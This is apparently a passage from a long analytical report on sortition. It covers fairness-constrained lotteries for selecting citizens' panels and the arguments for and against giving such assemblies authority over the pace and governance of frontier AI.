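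| Ball | 20 | 22 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the 25-year-old | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Around the 50-year-old | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1 |
| Chance of a seat | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2 |

Independent draws would pick the 30-year-old for both seats once in 49 draws. One way to avoid this is to choose among seven equally likely panels:

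- 20 and 30
- 20 and 50
- 22 and 50
- 22 and 60
- 25 and 60
- 25 and 70
- 30 and 70

Everyone is on exactly two of the seven panels. For q = 1, all seven panels are in the exact core. Even the panel of the 20- and 30-year-olds is in the core, because a group needs at least 3.5 people to claim a seat, and the three oldest people fall just short of that.

The plain lottery chooses among 21 pairs, and three of these include nobody under 50, although four of the seven people are 30 or under. The worst pair is the 60-year-old and the 70-year-old. If the 25-year-old represented the four youngest people instead, the distance from each of them to the nearest panel member would shrink by a factor of at least 6.

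### Why the factor is 6

The proof assumes that a rival panel P′ wins at a factor of 6 and derives a contradiction. At least |P′| · n/k objectors would each reduce their q-cost by more than a factor of 6 under P′. As in the proof for the plain lottery, we can sort them into at most |P′|/q clusters around anchors, but each new anchor is now the remaining objector with the highest q-cost under P′. Some cluster therefore has at least q · n/k people. Let R be its anchor's q-cost under P′. Everyone in the cluster shares a representative with the anchor and has a q-cost of at most R under P′, so everyone is within 2R of the anchor.

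The people in this cluster start with a total probability of at least q. Balls with a radius of at most 2R must take more than q − 1 of it. Otherwise, at least 1 would be left at radius 2R, and the ball around the anchor, which contains the whole cluster, would open and take it. Each ball takes only 1, so at least q of these balls contain someone from the cluster.

Each of these q balls supplies a different panel member. Any two people in a ball of radius 2R are at most 4R apart, so that panel member is within 4R of the cluster member in the ball, who is within 2R of the anchor. The anchor therefore has at least q panel members within 6R and can't be an objector.

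The choice of balls does not depend on q, so the same lottery works for every q at once. At q = 1, the factor improves to (3 + √17)/2, or about 3.56. *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (Kellerhals and Peters, 2023) achieves this factor for any q, but organisers must fix q in advance. Since people may disagree about how many similar members they need, covering every q may be worth the weaker factor.

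No fair lottery can guarantee a factor below 2 ex ante, meaning on average over the panels it might draw. A guarantee that holds ex post, for every panel, also holds ex ante, so no fair lottery can guarantee a factor below 2 ex post either. FairGreedyCapture's factor is therefore at most three times the best possible.

The algorithm also does more than the core requires. The group of 100 in a population of 1,000 gets fewer than its four seats in 41.9% of plain lotteries. With the algorithm, it gets exactly four every time, because its members are at distance 0 from each other and hold a total probability of 4, so four balls open immediately. At q = 1, the core alone would allow a panel with only one member of the group.

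### Auditing a panel

Organisers may want to check a panel chosen by another method, including a plain lottery. This requires finding the largest factor at which a rival could still defeat the panel, but there are too many possible rivals to test them all. Ebadian and Micha's auditing algorithm tests only n of them, one for each person j. The rival for j consists of j and the q − 1 people closest to j.

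For each of these rivals, the algorithm divides each person's q-cost under the actual panel by their q-cost under the rival. It ranks the results from highest to lowest and takes the one in position q · n/k, rounded up. Enough people to claim q seats would cut their q-cost by at least this factor by switching to the rival. The audit reports the highest factor across all n rivals.

For the panel of the 60- and 70-year-olds with q = 1, the best rival is the 25-year-old. The four youngest people would gain by factors of 8, about 12.7, infinity and 6. One seat requires four people, so the result of the audit is the fourth-highest factor, 6.

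The audit is exact at q = 1. For higher q it can miss larger rivals and so understate the violation. If the reported violation is *a*, the true violation is between *a* and 3*a* + 2, so a reported 1.5 could be as high as 6.5.

An audit can reveal a bad panel, but organisers can't simply redraw until a panel passes. That would favour people who belong to many acceptable panels, so people would no longer have equal chances of selection.

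### Tests on American and British survey data

Ebadian and Micha compared the two lotteries for a panel of 40, using survey data. Their first dataset, Adult, comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. They used five characteristics from it: sex, race, type of employer, marital status and education. These produce 1,513 distinct profiles. The second dataset covers 2,204 people in the United Kingdom who took part in the 2018 European Social Survey, and has about 250 characteristics.

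They built 100 distance metrics from each dataset. For a category such as marital status, two people are at distance 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as income, the distance is the difference between their values divided by the largest difference in the data. Each metric is a weighted sum of these distances, with its own random weights. They then drew one panel per metric from each lottery and audited it.

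FairGreedyCapture's average violation stayed below 1.6 on the American data and below 1.25 on the British data for every q from 1 to 40. These figures are far below the guaranteed limit of 6, but for q above 1 they come from an audit that can understate the violation.

The plain lottery did much worse on the American data for q up to about 12, but about as well for higher values. Its violation was unbounded in 84% of tests at q = 1, 9% at q = 2 and 36% at q = 3. These percentages look odd because a given group is more likely to fall short of three seats than of one. Ebadian and Micha attribute the failures to one profile, shared by about 8.3% of the population. A binomial calculation for a group of this size gives about 3%, 14% and 34%, which roughly fits the results for q = 2 and q = 3 but not for q = 1.

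This is probably because many more profiles qualify at q = 1, when any profile with at least 2.5% of the population deserves a seat. With only four profiles of exactly 2.5% each, the plain lottery would miss at least one in about 84% of draws. Few profiles qualify at q = 2, which requires 5% of the population, or at q = 3, which requires 7.5%.

An unbounded violation may also matter less than the name suggests. People with the same profile are at distance 0 from each other. If none of them has a seat, their distance to the nearest panel member rises from 0 to some positive number, which counts as infinitely worse even if that member differs from them only slightly in education.

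The plain lottery had no unbounded violations on the British data. With 250 characteristics, almost everyone is unique, and no profile covers more than 0.2% of the population. FairGreedyCapture still did better for low values of q, but the gap was small. Ebadian and Micha conclude in their earlier draft that the plain lottery is almost in the ex post core when people are well spread out. Constraining the lottery therefore helps more when the population contains large groups of very similar people, which depends partly on which characteristics organisers measure.

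### Quotas and the core

Most organisers already constrain the lottery with quotas for single characteristics. Ebadian and Micha's draft has an example of what such quotas can miss. Six people have three yes-or-no characteristics, which could be the following:

| Person | Graduate | Under 30 | Lives in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | yes |
| b | yes | no | no |
| c | no | no | yes |
| d | no | yes | no |
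| e | no | no | no |
| f | no | no | no |

Each category contains a third of the population, so a panel of three should have one graduate, one person under 30 and one city resident. The panel of b, c and d meets all three quotas. But e and f, who also make up a third of the population, have nobody like them on the panel.

The only other panel that meets the quotas is a, e and f. A fair lottery that always meets the quotas must therefore choose each of the two panels half the time. The panel that leaves e and f without a representative is outside the core at any factor, because a seat for either of them would reduce the distance to 0 for both. In this population, no lottery can give everyone an equal chance and also ensure that every panel drawn meets the single-characteristic quotas and is in the core.

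Quotas for combinations of characteristics would help. De Raaij, Procaccia and Psomas (2025) find in *Does Representation Guarantee Welfare?* that panels representing combinations of two or more characteristics generally guarantee better decisions for the population than panels representing each characteristic separately. But, as with stratified sampling, the combinations can outnumber the seats. The core avoids this problem because it applies only to groups large enough to deserve a seat.

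The core has the opposite weakness. It protects groups of people who are similar overall but can neglect a single characteristic that cuts across them. Ebadian and Micha acknowledge that it may not make a panel proportional on each characteristic. In some populations, the core allows an all-male panel. Suppose 960 people live in 40 villages, each with 12 men and 12 women, and need a panel of 40. The distance between two people is 0 if they share a village and sex, 1 if they share only a village, and 10 if they live in different villages. FairGreedyCapture takes one person from each village, and all 40 could be men. With q = 1, a rival panel with one woman would be better for the 12 women in her village, but a seat requires the support of 24 people. Adding women from other villages doesn't help, since each adds 12 supporters but raises the number required by 24.

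An all-male panel would be extremely unlikely. But if the draws in the villages are independent, men or women would hold at least 25 of the 40 seats in roughly 15% of draws, about as often as under a plain lottery. Many organisers would find that unacceptable.

Ebadian and Micha propose turning the balls into quotas. Organisers record which balls each person belongs to and require at least one panel member from each ball. They can then add ordinary quotas, such as one for women, and use the algorithms of Flanigan and colleagues to make the chances as equal as the quotas allow. This would work perfectly in the villages, but with the six people in the table, organisers would have to choose whether to relax a quota, the core or equal chances. The same method can draw a panel from volunteers, although *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that exactly equal chances are mathematically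 impossible when the pool is skewed.

Neither quotas nor the core can give every small group a seat on a single panel. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, therefore study permanent assemblies, such as the one in the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has had rotating panels since 2019. In their example, a panel has four seats, and the population is split into one group with half the people, one with a quarter and two with an eighth each. The two smallest groups deserve half a seat each, so they can take turns holding one seat.

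Making each panel proportional is difficult when the combined membership must also be proportional after every new panel. Kalaycı and Micha have an algorithm that does both while giving everyone an equal chance of selection, but its approximation factor grows exponentially with the number of panels. If they require only the combined membership to be proportional, the factor stays constant. This weaker requirement would suit an assembly that meets for years, but it wouldn't help a small group whose members are selected only after the decision it cares about.

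### Whether organisers know the right metric

FairGreedyCapture's guarantee holds only for the metric that organisers choose, and the wrong metric can give worse results than a plain lottery. Suppose the seven people in the earlier example are deciding how much risk to accept, so their attitude to risk matters rather than their age. The people aged 20, 25, 30 and 70 are cautious, and the other three are not. The cautious people are numerous enough to deserve a seat, but two of the constrained lottery's seven panels (22 with 50, and 22 with 60) leave them out. The plain lottery leaves them out in only three of its 21 pairs, so the constrained lottery is twice as likely to exclude the majority.

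The tests on survey data don't measure this danger. Ebadian and Micha drew 100 sets of random weights, but in each test the algorithm and the audit used the same set. Choosing the panel with one metric and auditing it with another would be a more revealing test.

Supporters of constrained lotteries can answer that organisers already make such choices whenever they set a quota for age or education. With a metric, organisers have to state how much each characteristic matters, and they can represent combinations that separate quotas miss. Supporters can add that an imperfect metric is still useful if it captures the divisions that matter most. FairGreedyCapture chooses partly at random within each ball, so characteristics that nobody recorded can still vary from draw to draw.

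Supporters of the plain lottery doubt that a single correct metric exists. Ebadian and Micha acknowledge that people may care about different characteristics and leave this problem for future work. For example, a young nurse may feel closer to an older nurse than to a young banker, while the banker cares mainly about age. Organisers using the plain lottery don't have to decide which of them is right, but those using FairGreedyCapture do, and their decision determines which groups can be sure of a seat.

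## Why let assemblies steer frontier AI

Most advocates of citizens' assemblies on frontier AI argue from democratic legitimacy, saying that people who have to live with a technology deserve a say in it. In September 2026 Landemore and Tang added a game-theoretic argument that an assembly could help rival companies and governments trust each other enough to slow down.

### The argument from democratic legitimacy

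In May 2023 Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of utopian claims about AI, both told the US Congress that AI needed a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) point out in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that neither mentioned the public. They argue that AI is a global political and ethical problem that experts alone can't settle, and that the billions of people it will affect should take part. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) adds that elected officials shouldn't decide alone what AI is for either.

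The 2023 proposal combines a global assembly with local ones. The global assembly would agree on limits for AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then work out policies for their own political systems. The United Nations would commission the process, because Landemore and colleagues consider it the most likely source of legitimacy at the global level. Specialists in AI and in participatory democracy would help design and run the process, and former assembly members from both the Global North and the Global South would join the governing body.

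The main precedent for assemblies on frontier AI is the Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens and a multilingual website with 5 million visitors. It showed that assemblies can work across borders and languages. But the European Union already had a parliament and a commission that could respond to the panels, and the world has nothing equivalent.

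The essay makes one claim about justice and another about results. The first is that people affected by AI are entitled to a say. This is a strong objection to leaving decisions to a few companies, but it doesn't by itself justify a lottery. A referendum would include every voter, whereas a global assembly of 1,000 would have one seat for about eight million people. Tang seems to have recognised this early on. In a conversation with Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, published by Taiwan's digital ministry, moda, Tang said that global deliberation needs three methods at once, of which randomly selected assemblies are only one.

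Advocates argue that randomly selected people produce recommendations that better match the wider population's preferences, and that the public is more likely to accept them. The Citizens' Track on AI similarly warns in its white paper that AI policy made without the people it affects will "risk public backlash". Recent American polls suggest that policy and public opinion have diverged. In the five national polls compared in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

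The government can learn more about what the public wants from an assembly than from the existing polls. The pollsters all worded their questions differently, and knowing that people want to slow down gives the government little idea of how much slower they want to go or what they would give up for it. An assembly can ask its members about those trade-offs after they have heard opposing arguments.

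### A constitution in three tiers

In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a faster plan. The essay responds to "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for society's benefit, but gave society itself no part in the steering. Landemore would still prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, ending in a global one, but fears that there may not be enough time. The plan therefore begins with something quick and adds slower tiers if time allows:

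1. **Consultation through AI models.** ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. They would ask users what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a draft that shows where regions disagree.
2. **Online deliberation.** People would discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI systems as facilitators, and could correct or replace its recommendations.
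3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Countries and regions would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. The UN would then convene a global assembly to ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The result would be a global constitution for AI. Landemore compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. Countries and companies that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and to preferential deals on chips and computing power.

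Only the third tier relies on sortition. In the first, participants are chatbot users who choose to answer, so people do not have anything close to an equal chance of being selected. Landemore accepts that this limits the draft's legitimacy, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those corrections often took more than a century, and the proposal starts with chatbots because there may be only a few years. If time does run out, the chatbot draft, which is the least representative, will be the only one.

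The first tier also depends on the companies that the constitution is supposed to restrain. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those societies, so they could distort what users told them. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would at least leave a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control all of them.

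The penalties for refusing look weakest against the United States, the country that matters most. American companies design most of the world's advanced chips, so other countries can hardly threaten to cut it off. Landemore thinks the US would still not want to risk its diplomatic credibility or its place in joint research.

### Who would convene the panel, and with what power

Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, worked with two partners on a set of more modest options. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists five, including a global assembly and deliberative review, in which regional panels would meet before a summit or a scientific report and delegates would then present the panels' views.

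Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which its organisers launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It took up climate change first and planned to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026. Patel and Wilson argue that power over AI is global, while national regulators mostly respond to harm after it has happened. They are not neutral, since Patel directs the assembly and Wilson runs Iswe, one of the organisations behind it. But they admit that few experiments in public deliberation on AI have had a realistic strategy for influencing the people in power. One of their remedies is "institutional docking", presumably a formal link between the assembly and a body with authority.

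The Citizens' Track on AI is trying to create such a link at the UN. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that the campaign's white paper came out on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The campaign wants local community assemblies to feed into the Dialogue permanently, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for them. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) adds that people in different countries express many of the same hopes and fears about AI once they have had time for informed discussion.

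Governments may not share those priorities. Tang (2026), in *Who Controls AI?*, says that of all the groups that sent the Dialogue written submissions, only governments put building countries' AI capacity first, while almost everyone else put safety first. This suggests diplomats represent the public poorly, although the other submissions came from companies, researchers and civil society groups rather than from randomly selected citizens.

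The legal scholar Kevin Frazier would give a panel more power, but only in the United States. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans. A constitution here is a developer's statement of the values its model should follow. Members would have three months of briefings and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from entries submitted by AI companies, research organisations and any members of the public who can gather 100,000 signatures. Federal contracts would then require models trained on one of the three.

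Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. Frazier also expects large private customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. The weak point is the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that would help compile the briefings, analyse the entries and decide when to recall the council early. Those tasks could give it considerable influence over the outcome, even without a vote.

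| Proposal | Who convenes or selects the panel | Whom it represents | What power it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and colleagues, 2023 | The UN commissions it, and independent specialists help to run it | The world, plus local populations | Writes a bill of rights for AI and proposes local policies |
| Landemore, 2026 | AI companies start the consultation, and the UN convenes the final assembly | Chatbot users at first, then citizens of every country | Adopts a constitution with moral force |
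| Deliberative review, Connected by Data | Organisers of regional panels | People in each region | Advises summits and scientific bodies |
| Global Citizens' Assembly, Patel and Wilson | A permanent organisation with support from several states | The world | Influences governments and companies |
| Citizens' Track on AI | Local organisers, with a link to the UN | Communities that AI affects | Advises the UN dialogue and local decision-makers |
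| People's AI Constitution Council, Frazier | A random draw, though Frazier doesn't say who would run it | The United States | Sets a condition for federal contracts |

The panels that would represent the most people have the least power, except for Frazier's council, which relies on an existing government's purchasing power. But the council would affect only how models behave, so a company could follow an approved constitution and still develop new models as fast as before.

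Tang also says that for each category of AI risk, Taiwan brings together the people harmed by the systems involved, and they set the terms on which those systems may enter the country. Such a panel isn't meant to mirror the whole population.

### Pacing frontier AI as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang's September essay on the speed of AI development describes a race between AI companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the larger race as an excuse to oppose binding rules, saying that China would win if America slowed down.

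Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will. In their comparison, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country can gain by racing on alone.

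To illustrate the difference, suppose that two countries, A and B, can each pace or race. If both pace, there is no risk of disaster and each gets 4. If either races, there is a 50% chance of a disaster, which leaves both with 0. If there is no disaster, two racing countries get 4 each, while a country that races alone takes the lead and gets 6, and the one that paced falls behind and gets 0. The table shows the average results, with A's first.

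| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will pace, A should pace too, since 4 is better than 3. If A is sure that B will race, A should race, since 2 is better than 0. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pacing is better only if p is above two-thirds.

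With more participants, each must be very reliable. Suppose a company has five rivals and the same payoffs apply, but a single racer can spoil the slowdown. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, all five do so only 59% of the time. That is below two-thirds, so the company should race, even though it would prefer a joint slowdown and its rivals are fairly trustworthy.

The argument depends on how dangerous racing seems. If A puts the chance of disaster at 10% instead of 50%, racing alone is worth 5.4 and racing together 3.6. A should then race whatever B does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. Assurance doesn't help, because even if A is certain that B will pace, A does better by racing. With these numbers, the stag hunt requires a risk of disaster above one-third. Two governments with the same goals could therefore be playing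 different games because they disagree about the risk.

The companies' behaviour fits the stag hunt reasonably well. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, although a chief executive risks little by endorsing a slowdown that hasn't begun. The US government's behaviour is harder to fit to that model. In September 2026, Hendrix reports, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes this sees the lead as the biggest prize, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma does. If that is Washington's settled view, the companies also still have their excuse for not slowing down.

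### A witness that rivals could believe

Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs verification and a witness whom all parties find credible. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace. But a rival company has little reason to trust evaluators who work on that company's own terms, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an independent global assembly.

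If members were chosen by lottery, neither Washington nor Beijing could fill the panel with allies, and nobody could bribe or threaten members before the draw, because nobody would know who they were. Venice and Florence used lotteries partly for this reason. Most members would also have no career in AI to protect.

Proportionality, however, could reduce the panel's credibility with the American and Chinese governments, the two it most needs to convince. A plain global lottery for 100 seats would select about four Americans and 17 Chinese citizens on average, and between 1% and 2% of draws would include no Americans. An American administration seems very unlikely to rely on such a panel for national security decisions. Equal numbers of American and Chinese members might make both governments more comfortable, but an American would then have about four times a Chinese citizen's chance of a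 seat. It would also be hard to guarantee the independence of members who have to go home to a government that punishes dissent.

### Assurance without binding power

An assembly may be effective even without binding power. In a stag hunt, nobody has to force the hunters to stay, because each wants to stay if the others will. A public recommendation could give everyone the same standard and starting date, and each side would know that the others had heard it too.

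An assembly that gains nothing from anyone's lead might even be more convincing than the participants' own promises. In the table, A benefits when B paces, whether A intends to pace (4 instead of 0) or to race (3 instead of 2). A would therefore encourage B to pace either way, so B learns nothing from A's promise.

Assembly members can't check for themselves what happens inside a data centre, so they depend on inspectors for the facts. They can judge whether a standard is acceptable and whether inspectors received the access they asked for, if lay people are able to assess such things. But an assembly's recommendations can't replace inspections that a government refuses to allow.

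Fast verification is valuable even without penalties. Suppose A could discover early that B had started racing, and catch up in time to get 1.5 instead of 0. The expected payoff from pacing would then be 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and A should pace whenever p is above one-third, half the previous threshold. An assembly that needs months to prepare can't verify this quickly, but it could approve the inspectors and their rules in advance.

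Companies could set up much of this system without an assembly. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer stop certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers receive a warning and stop related work, and they resume only after analysing the danger and putting safeguards in place. An assembly could still decide how much danger should trigger a pause and what would justify ending it, since those are partly questions of values. However, the scheme covers only developers, so it does not solve the race between governments.

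Tang's experience in Taiwan suggests that a panel needs more than credibility. Tang says that participation tools "change nothing" unless someone in authority commits beforehand to respond. Taiwan's 2024 assembly on deepfake scam advertisements had such a commitment, although the government didn't promise to carry out the assembly's recommendations. The Cabinet was already advancing a bill on the subject, so the assembly was working with a government that wanted to act. It therefore provides little evidence of how an assembly would fare under a government that would rather race to develop frontier AI.

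Landemore and Tang's assembly could probably strengthen a slowdown that the American and Chinese governments already preferred and had agreed to let inspectors verify. If either government preferred to race, the assembly would have to change that government's mind, most plausibly through public pressure. American politicians could lose votes for ignoring a well-known assembly, because many voters already want AI to slow down. China's leaders face no competitive national election, so the pressure would fall mainly on the American government and make it more afraid of slowing down alone.

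## Why withhold that authority from assemblies

Some critics would limit citizens' assemblies to giving advice, for reasons that have little to do with whether ordinary people are competent to govern. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, set competence aside and ask what would keep randomly selected people working for the public once they had real power. Other critics ask why everyone else should have to obey an assembly's decisions.

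How much these objections matter depends on the assembly's authority, which can take three forms. An advisory assembly makes recommendations that a government or company may reject. An agenda-setting assembly writes a proposal that voters or a parliament must then accept or reject. A binding assembly settles the matter by its own vote.

### Deferring to people who have changed their minds

If an assembly's decisions are binding, everyone outside it has to defer to the members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that this deference would be blind, meaning that people would have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense, but someone who knows nothing about AI safety tests can avoid doing so by following the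 advice of an organisation that shares their values.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, questions whether people can trust an assembly because its members resemble them. Lafont accepts that the members do so on the first day. But organisers hold assemblies because they expect members' views to change as they hear evidence and argue with each other, so by the last day the members may think quite differently from people who didn't take part. Lafont thinks advocates can say that the panel's judgement is better than the public's or that it is the public's, but not both. And if better judgement is what matters, it isn't clear why the panel should mirror the population. Organisers could add experts or foreigners, or exclude people who are likely to be biased, as courts do with juries.

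Supporters answer that the panel shows what the public would think if everyone could learn and deliberate. Lafont replies that it shows, at most, what the majority would think. The outvoted members heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion, so people outside the panel can't know which side they would have joined. LSJ's *Citizens assemblies reclaiming the normative power of law* describes a citizens' jury so divided that minority members wrote their own report, and the majority heckled them as they presented it.

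Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, sees plenty of reasonable middle ground between the two. In one of Goodin's examples, a citizen accepts majority decisions because of a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont concedes that this citizen isn't deferring blindly.

The same reasoning gives panels some support. Suppose 60% of the public would favour a pause in AI development after hearing the evidence. A plain lottery for 100 seats would then produce a majority for the pause about 97% of the time, and a random member of the public would agree with the panel's decision about 59% of the time. That is only slightly better than a coin toss, and it offers no reassurance to people who already know their values are unusual, such as someone who cares far more than most about faster medical research.

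Pénigaud de Mourgues, in *The Oasis and the Mirage. Lottocracy as a Test for Democratic Theory*, doubts that an assembly could simply demand obedience. With no other claim to authority, it would need the public's consent, so it would have to explain its decisions. Landemore would go further and let outsiders contribute through "open democracy", a model that newDemocracy's *Politics Without Politicians* (2020) describes as rule by lot combined with crowdsourcing. Explanations and outside contributions would help people understand a decision and perhaps improve it, but a panel with binding authority could still decide against everyone it had listened to.

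Lafont also thinks decisions made without the public are fragile. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed protecting criminal sentencing from populist politicians by handing it to a commission of experts and citizens. Lafont answers that Europeans are safe from the return of the death penalty because most of them firmly reject it. If a panel limited AI model training and nobody had persuaded the public, a politician could campaign against the limit at the next election.

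Lafont does see a use for panels that advise the public. When a panel hears the evidence and still agrees with majority opinion, a government that acts against that opinion can no longer blame public ignorance. This could matter in the United States, where most adults tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Panels could also alert people to technologies whose risks they have never considered. Lafont's example is gene editing, and new ways of training AI would be another.

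### An equal chance of having power over others

In *Lottocracy* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing elected legislatures with 20 bodies whose members would be chosen by lot for three-year terms. He considers this more equal than elections because everyone would have the same chance of holding office.

Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, replies with a thought experiment. Every day, a lottery makes one person the slave of another for that day. Everyone has the same chance of either role, and nobody keeps it for long, but the two people are obviously not equals while it lasts. Umbers accepts lotteries for things that people can't share equally, but everyone can have a vote.

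This objection applies to the plain lottery's fairness. In Frazier's proposed council of 100 Americans, each person would have roughly a one in three million chance of a seat. After the draw, only those 100 people would have power over federal contracts.

Elected politicians also have more power than their voters, but voters share equally in choosing them and can remove them later. The objection is therefore about people in charge whom nobody can remove. It already applies to frontier AI, because the public can't vote out the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a lottery would at least spread their power more widely. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to leave decisions to the companies, but a weaker one to someone who wants elected governments to regulate them.

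### Members who never face re-election

A lottery protects an assembly's members from bribes only until the draw.

Landa and Pevnick argue that an elected politician has more reason than a single voter to study the issues, because the politician has far more influence. The politician also wants to be re-elected, and so has a reason to use that influence for the voters' benefit. Voters needn't follow the details of policy for this to work, since they can judge by the results. Members chosen by lot would have the influence but no election to win, a combination Landa and Pevnick call "outright dangerous".

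Their main example is a trade group known for giving former legislators well-paid jobs. A politician who favours the group too openly may lose the next election, but a member chosen by lottery will leave office regardless of how they vote. Since they are unlikely to be chosen again, pleasing the group may be the best way to profit from their selection. If a panel of 100 were about to vote 52 to 48 to delay a new AI model, the company developing it would have to win over only three members to prevent the delay.

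Landa and Pevnick consider three protections and find problems with all of them:

- **Civic duty.** Some members would refuse to sell their votes, but a system shouldn't depend on people giving up large rewards.
- **Punishment.** Athens punished officials who abused their positions. The threat would put cautious people off serving, and quotas for age or education wouldn't correct for their absence.
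- **Resemblance to the public.** A representative panel is unlikely to pass a law that most people would hate. But holding office gives members interests that the rest of the public lacks, such as higher pay for themselves or a future job with a company they have helped.

*A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) suggests secret ballots, which would make it harder for a company to check that it got the vote it paid for. But lobbyists could still reward members for what they say in public debates, and secret ballots would also hide members' votes from the public.

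A more fundamental reply is that Landa and Pevnick compare rule by lot with well-designed elections, which few countries have. *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become Before*…, a response to Lafont by a former sceptic of rule by lot, compares it with American democracy as it is. The sceptic used to favour elections because of the risk of corruption under rule by lot, but now considers the corruption in American politics worse. Supporters can add that a panel on AI might meet for only a few weekends, which gives lobbyists much less time than a three-year term.

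The record of past assemblies doesn't show whether companies would try to influence one with more power. Landa and Pevnick think companies have left assemblies alone because there was little to gain. Most assemblies could only give advice. British Columbia's did set the agenda for a referendum, but on the voting system, where it was hard to predict who would win or lose. A vote to stop a training run would clearly hurt the company involved, which would have a great deal of money to spend on influencing the result.

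### Capture by organisers and funders

A company can sway an assembly without bribing its members if it can influence what they hear. Political theorists use "capture" to mean any process by which a narrow interest gains control of a public body, and both organisers and lobbyists can capture an assembly.

Members usually arrive with little knowledge of the subject, so they depend on the staff who brief them. Landa and Pevnick see a trade-off in how long members serve. Members who serve briefly never learn enough to challenge officials, who can also delay any policy they dislike until the members have gone. Longer terms make members more independent of officials but give lobbyists more time to get to know them.

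Guerrero's solution is a learning phase in which members hear from experts, advocates and people the issue affects. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* questions whether this would undo the influence of the media that members followed before the draw. Whoever chooses the speakers could also invite only experts who think current safety tests are adequate, and the members might never find out that others disagree. Letting members call their own witnesses would help, but only about a third of the processes in the OECD's data allowed this.

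Choosing the question may give an organiser even more influence. Suppose an AI company pays for an assembly on how its chatbot should answer political questions. Even with balanced briefings and honest members, the assembly would never discuss whether the company should build a more powerful model. The company could then cite the assembly as proof that it listens to the public.

Landemore lists several exercises that AI companies have already funded, and they show why this concern is realistic. Meta's first forum, in 2022, gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later ones covered chatbots' transparency, their cultural sensitivity and how long companies should keep data. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. These are worthwhile questions, but they concern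 how products should behave. As Landemore describes them, none of these exercises asked whether the company should slow down or who should control it.

Landemore advised OpenAI on its 2023 programme, which funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. Despite this experience, Landemore asks AI companies to pay for a global consultation, because no government is moving fast enough. The later stages would have public funding, and the UN would ensure that the companies didn't own the process. If those stages never happen, the only consultation will be one that the companies paid for and whose questions they chose.

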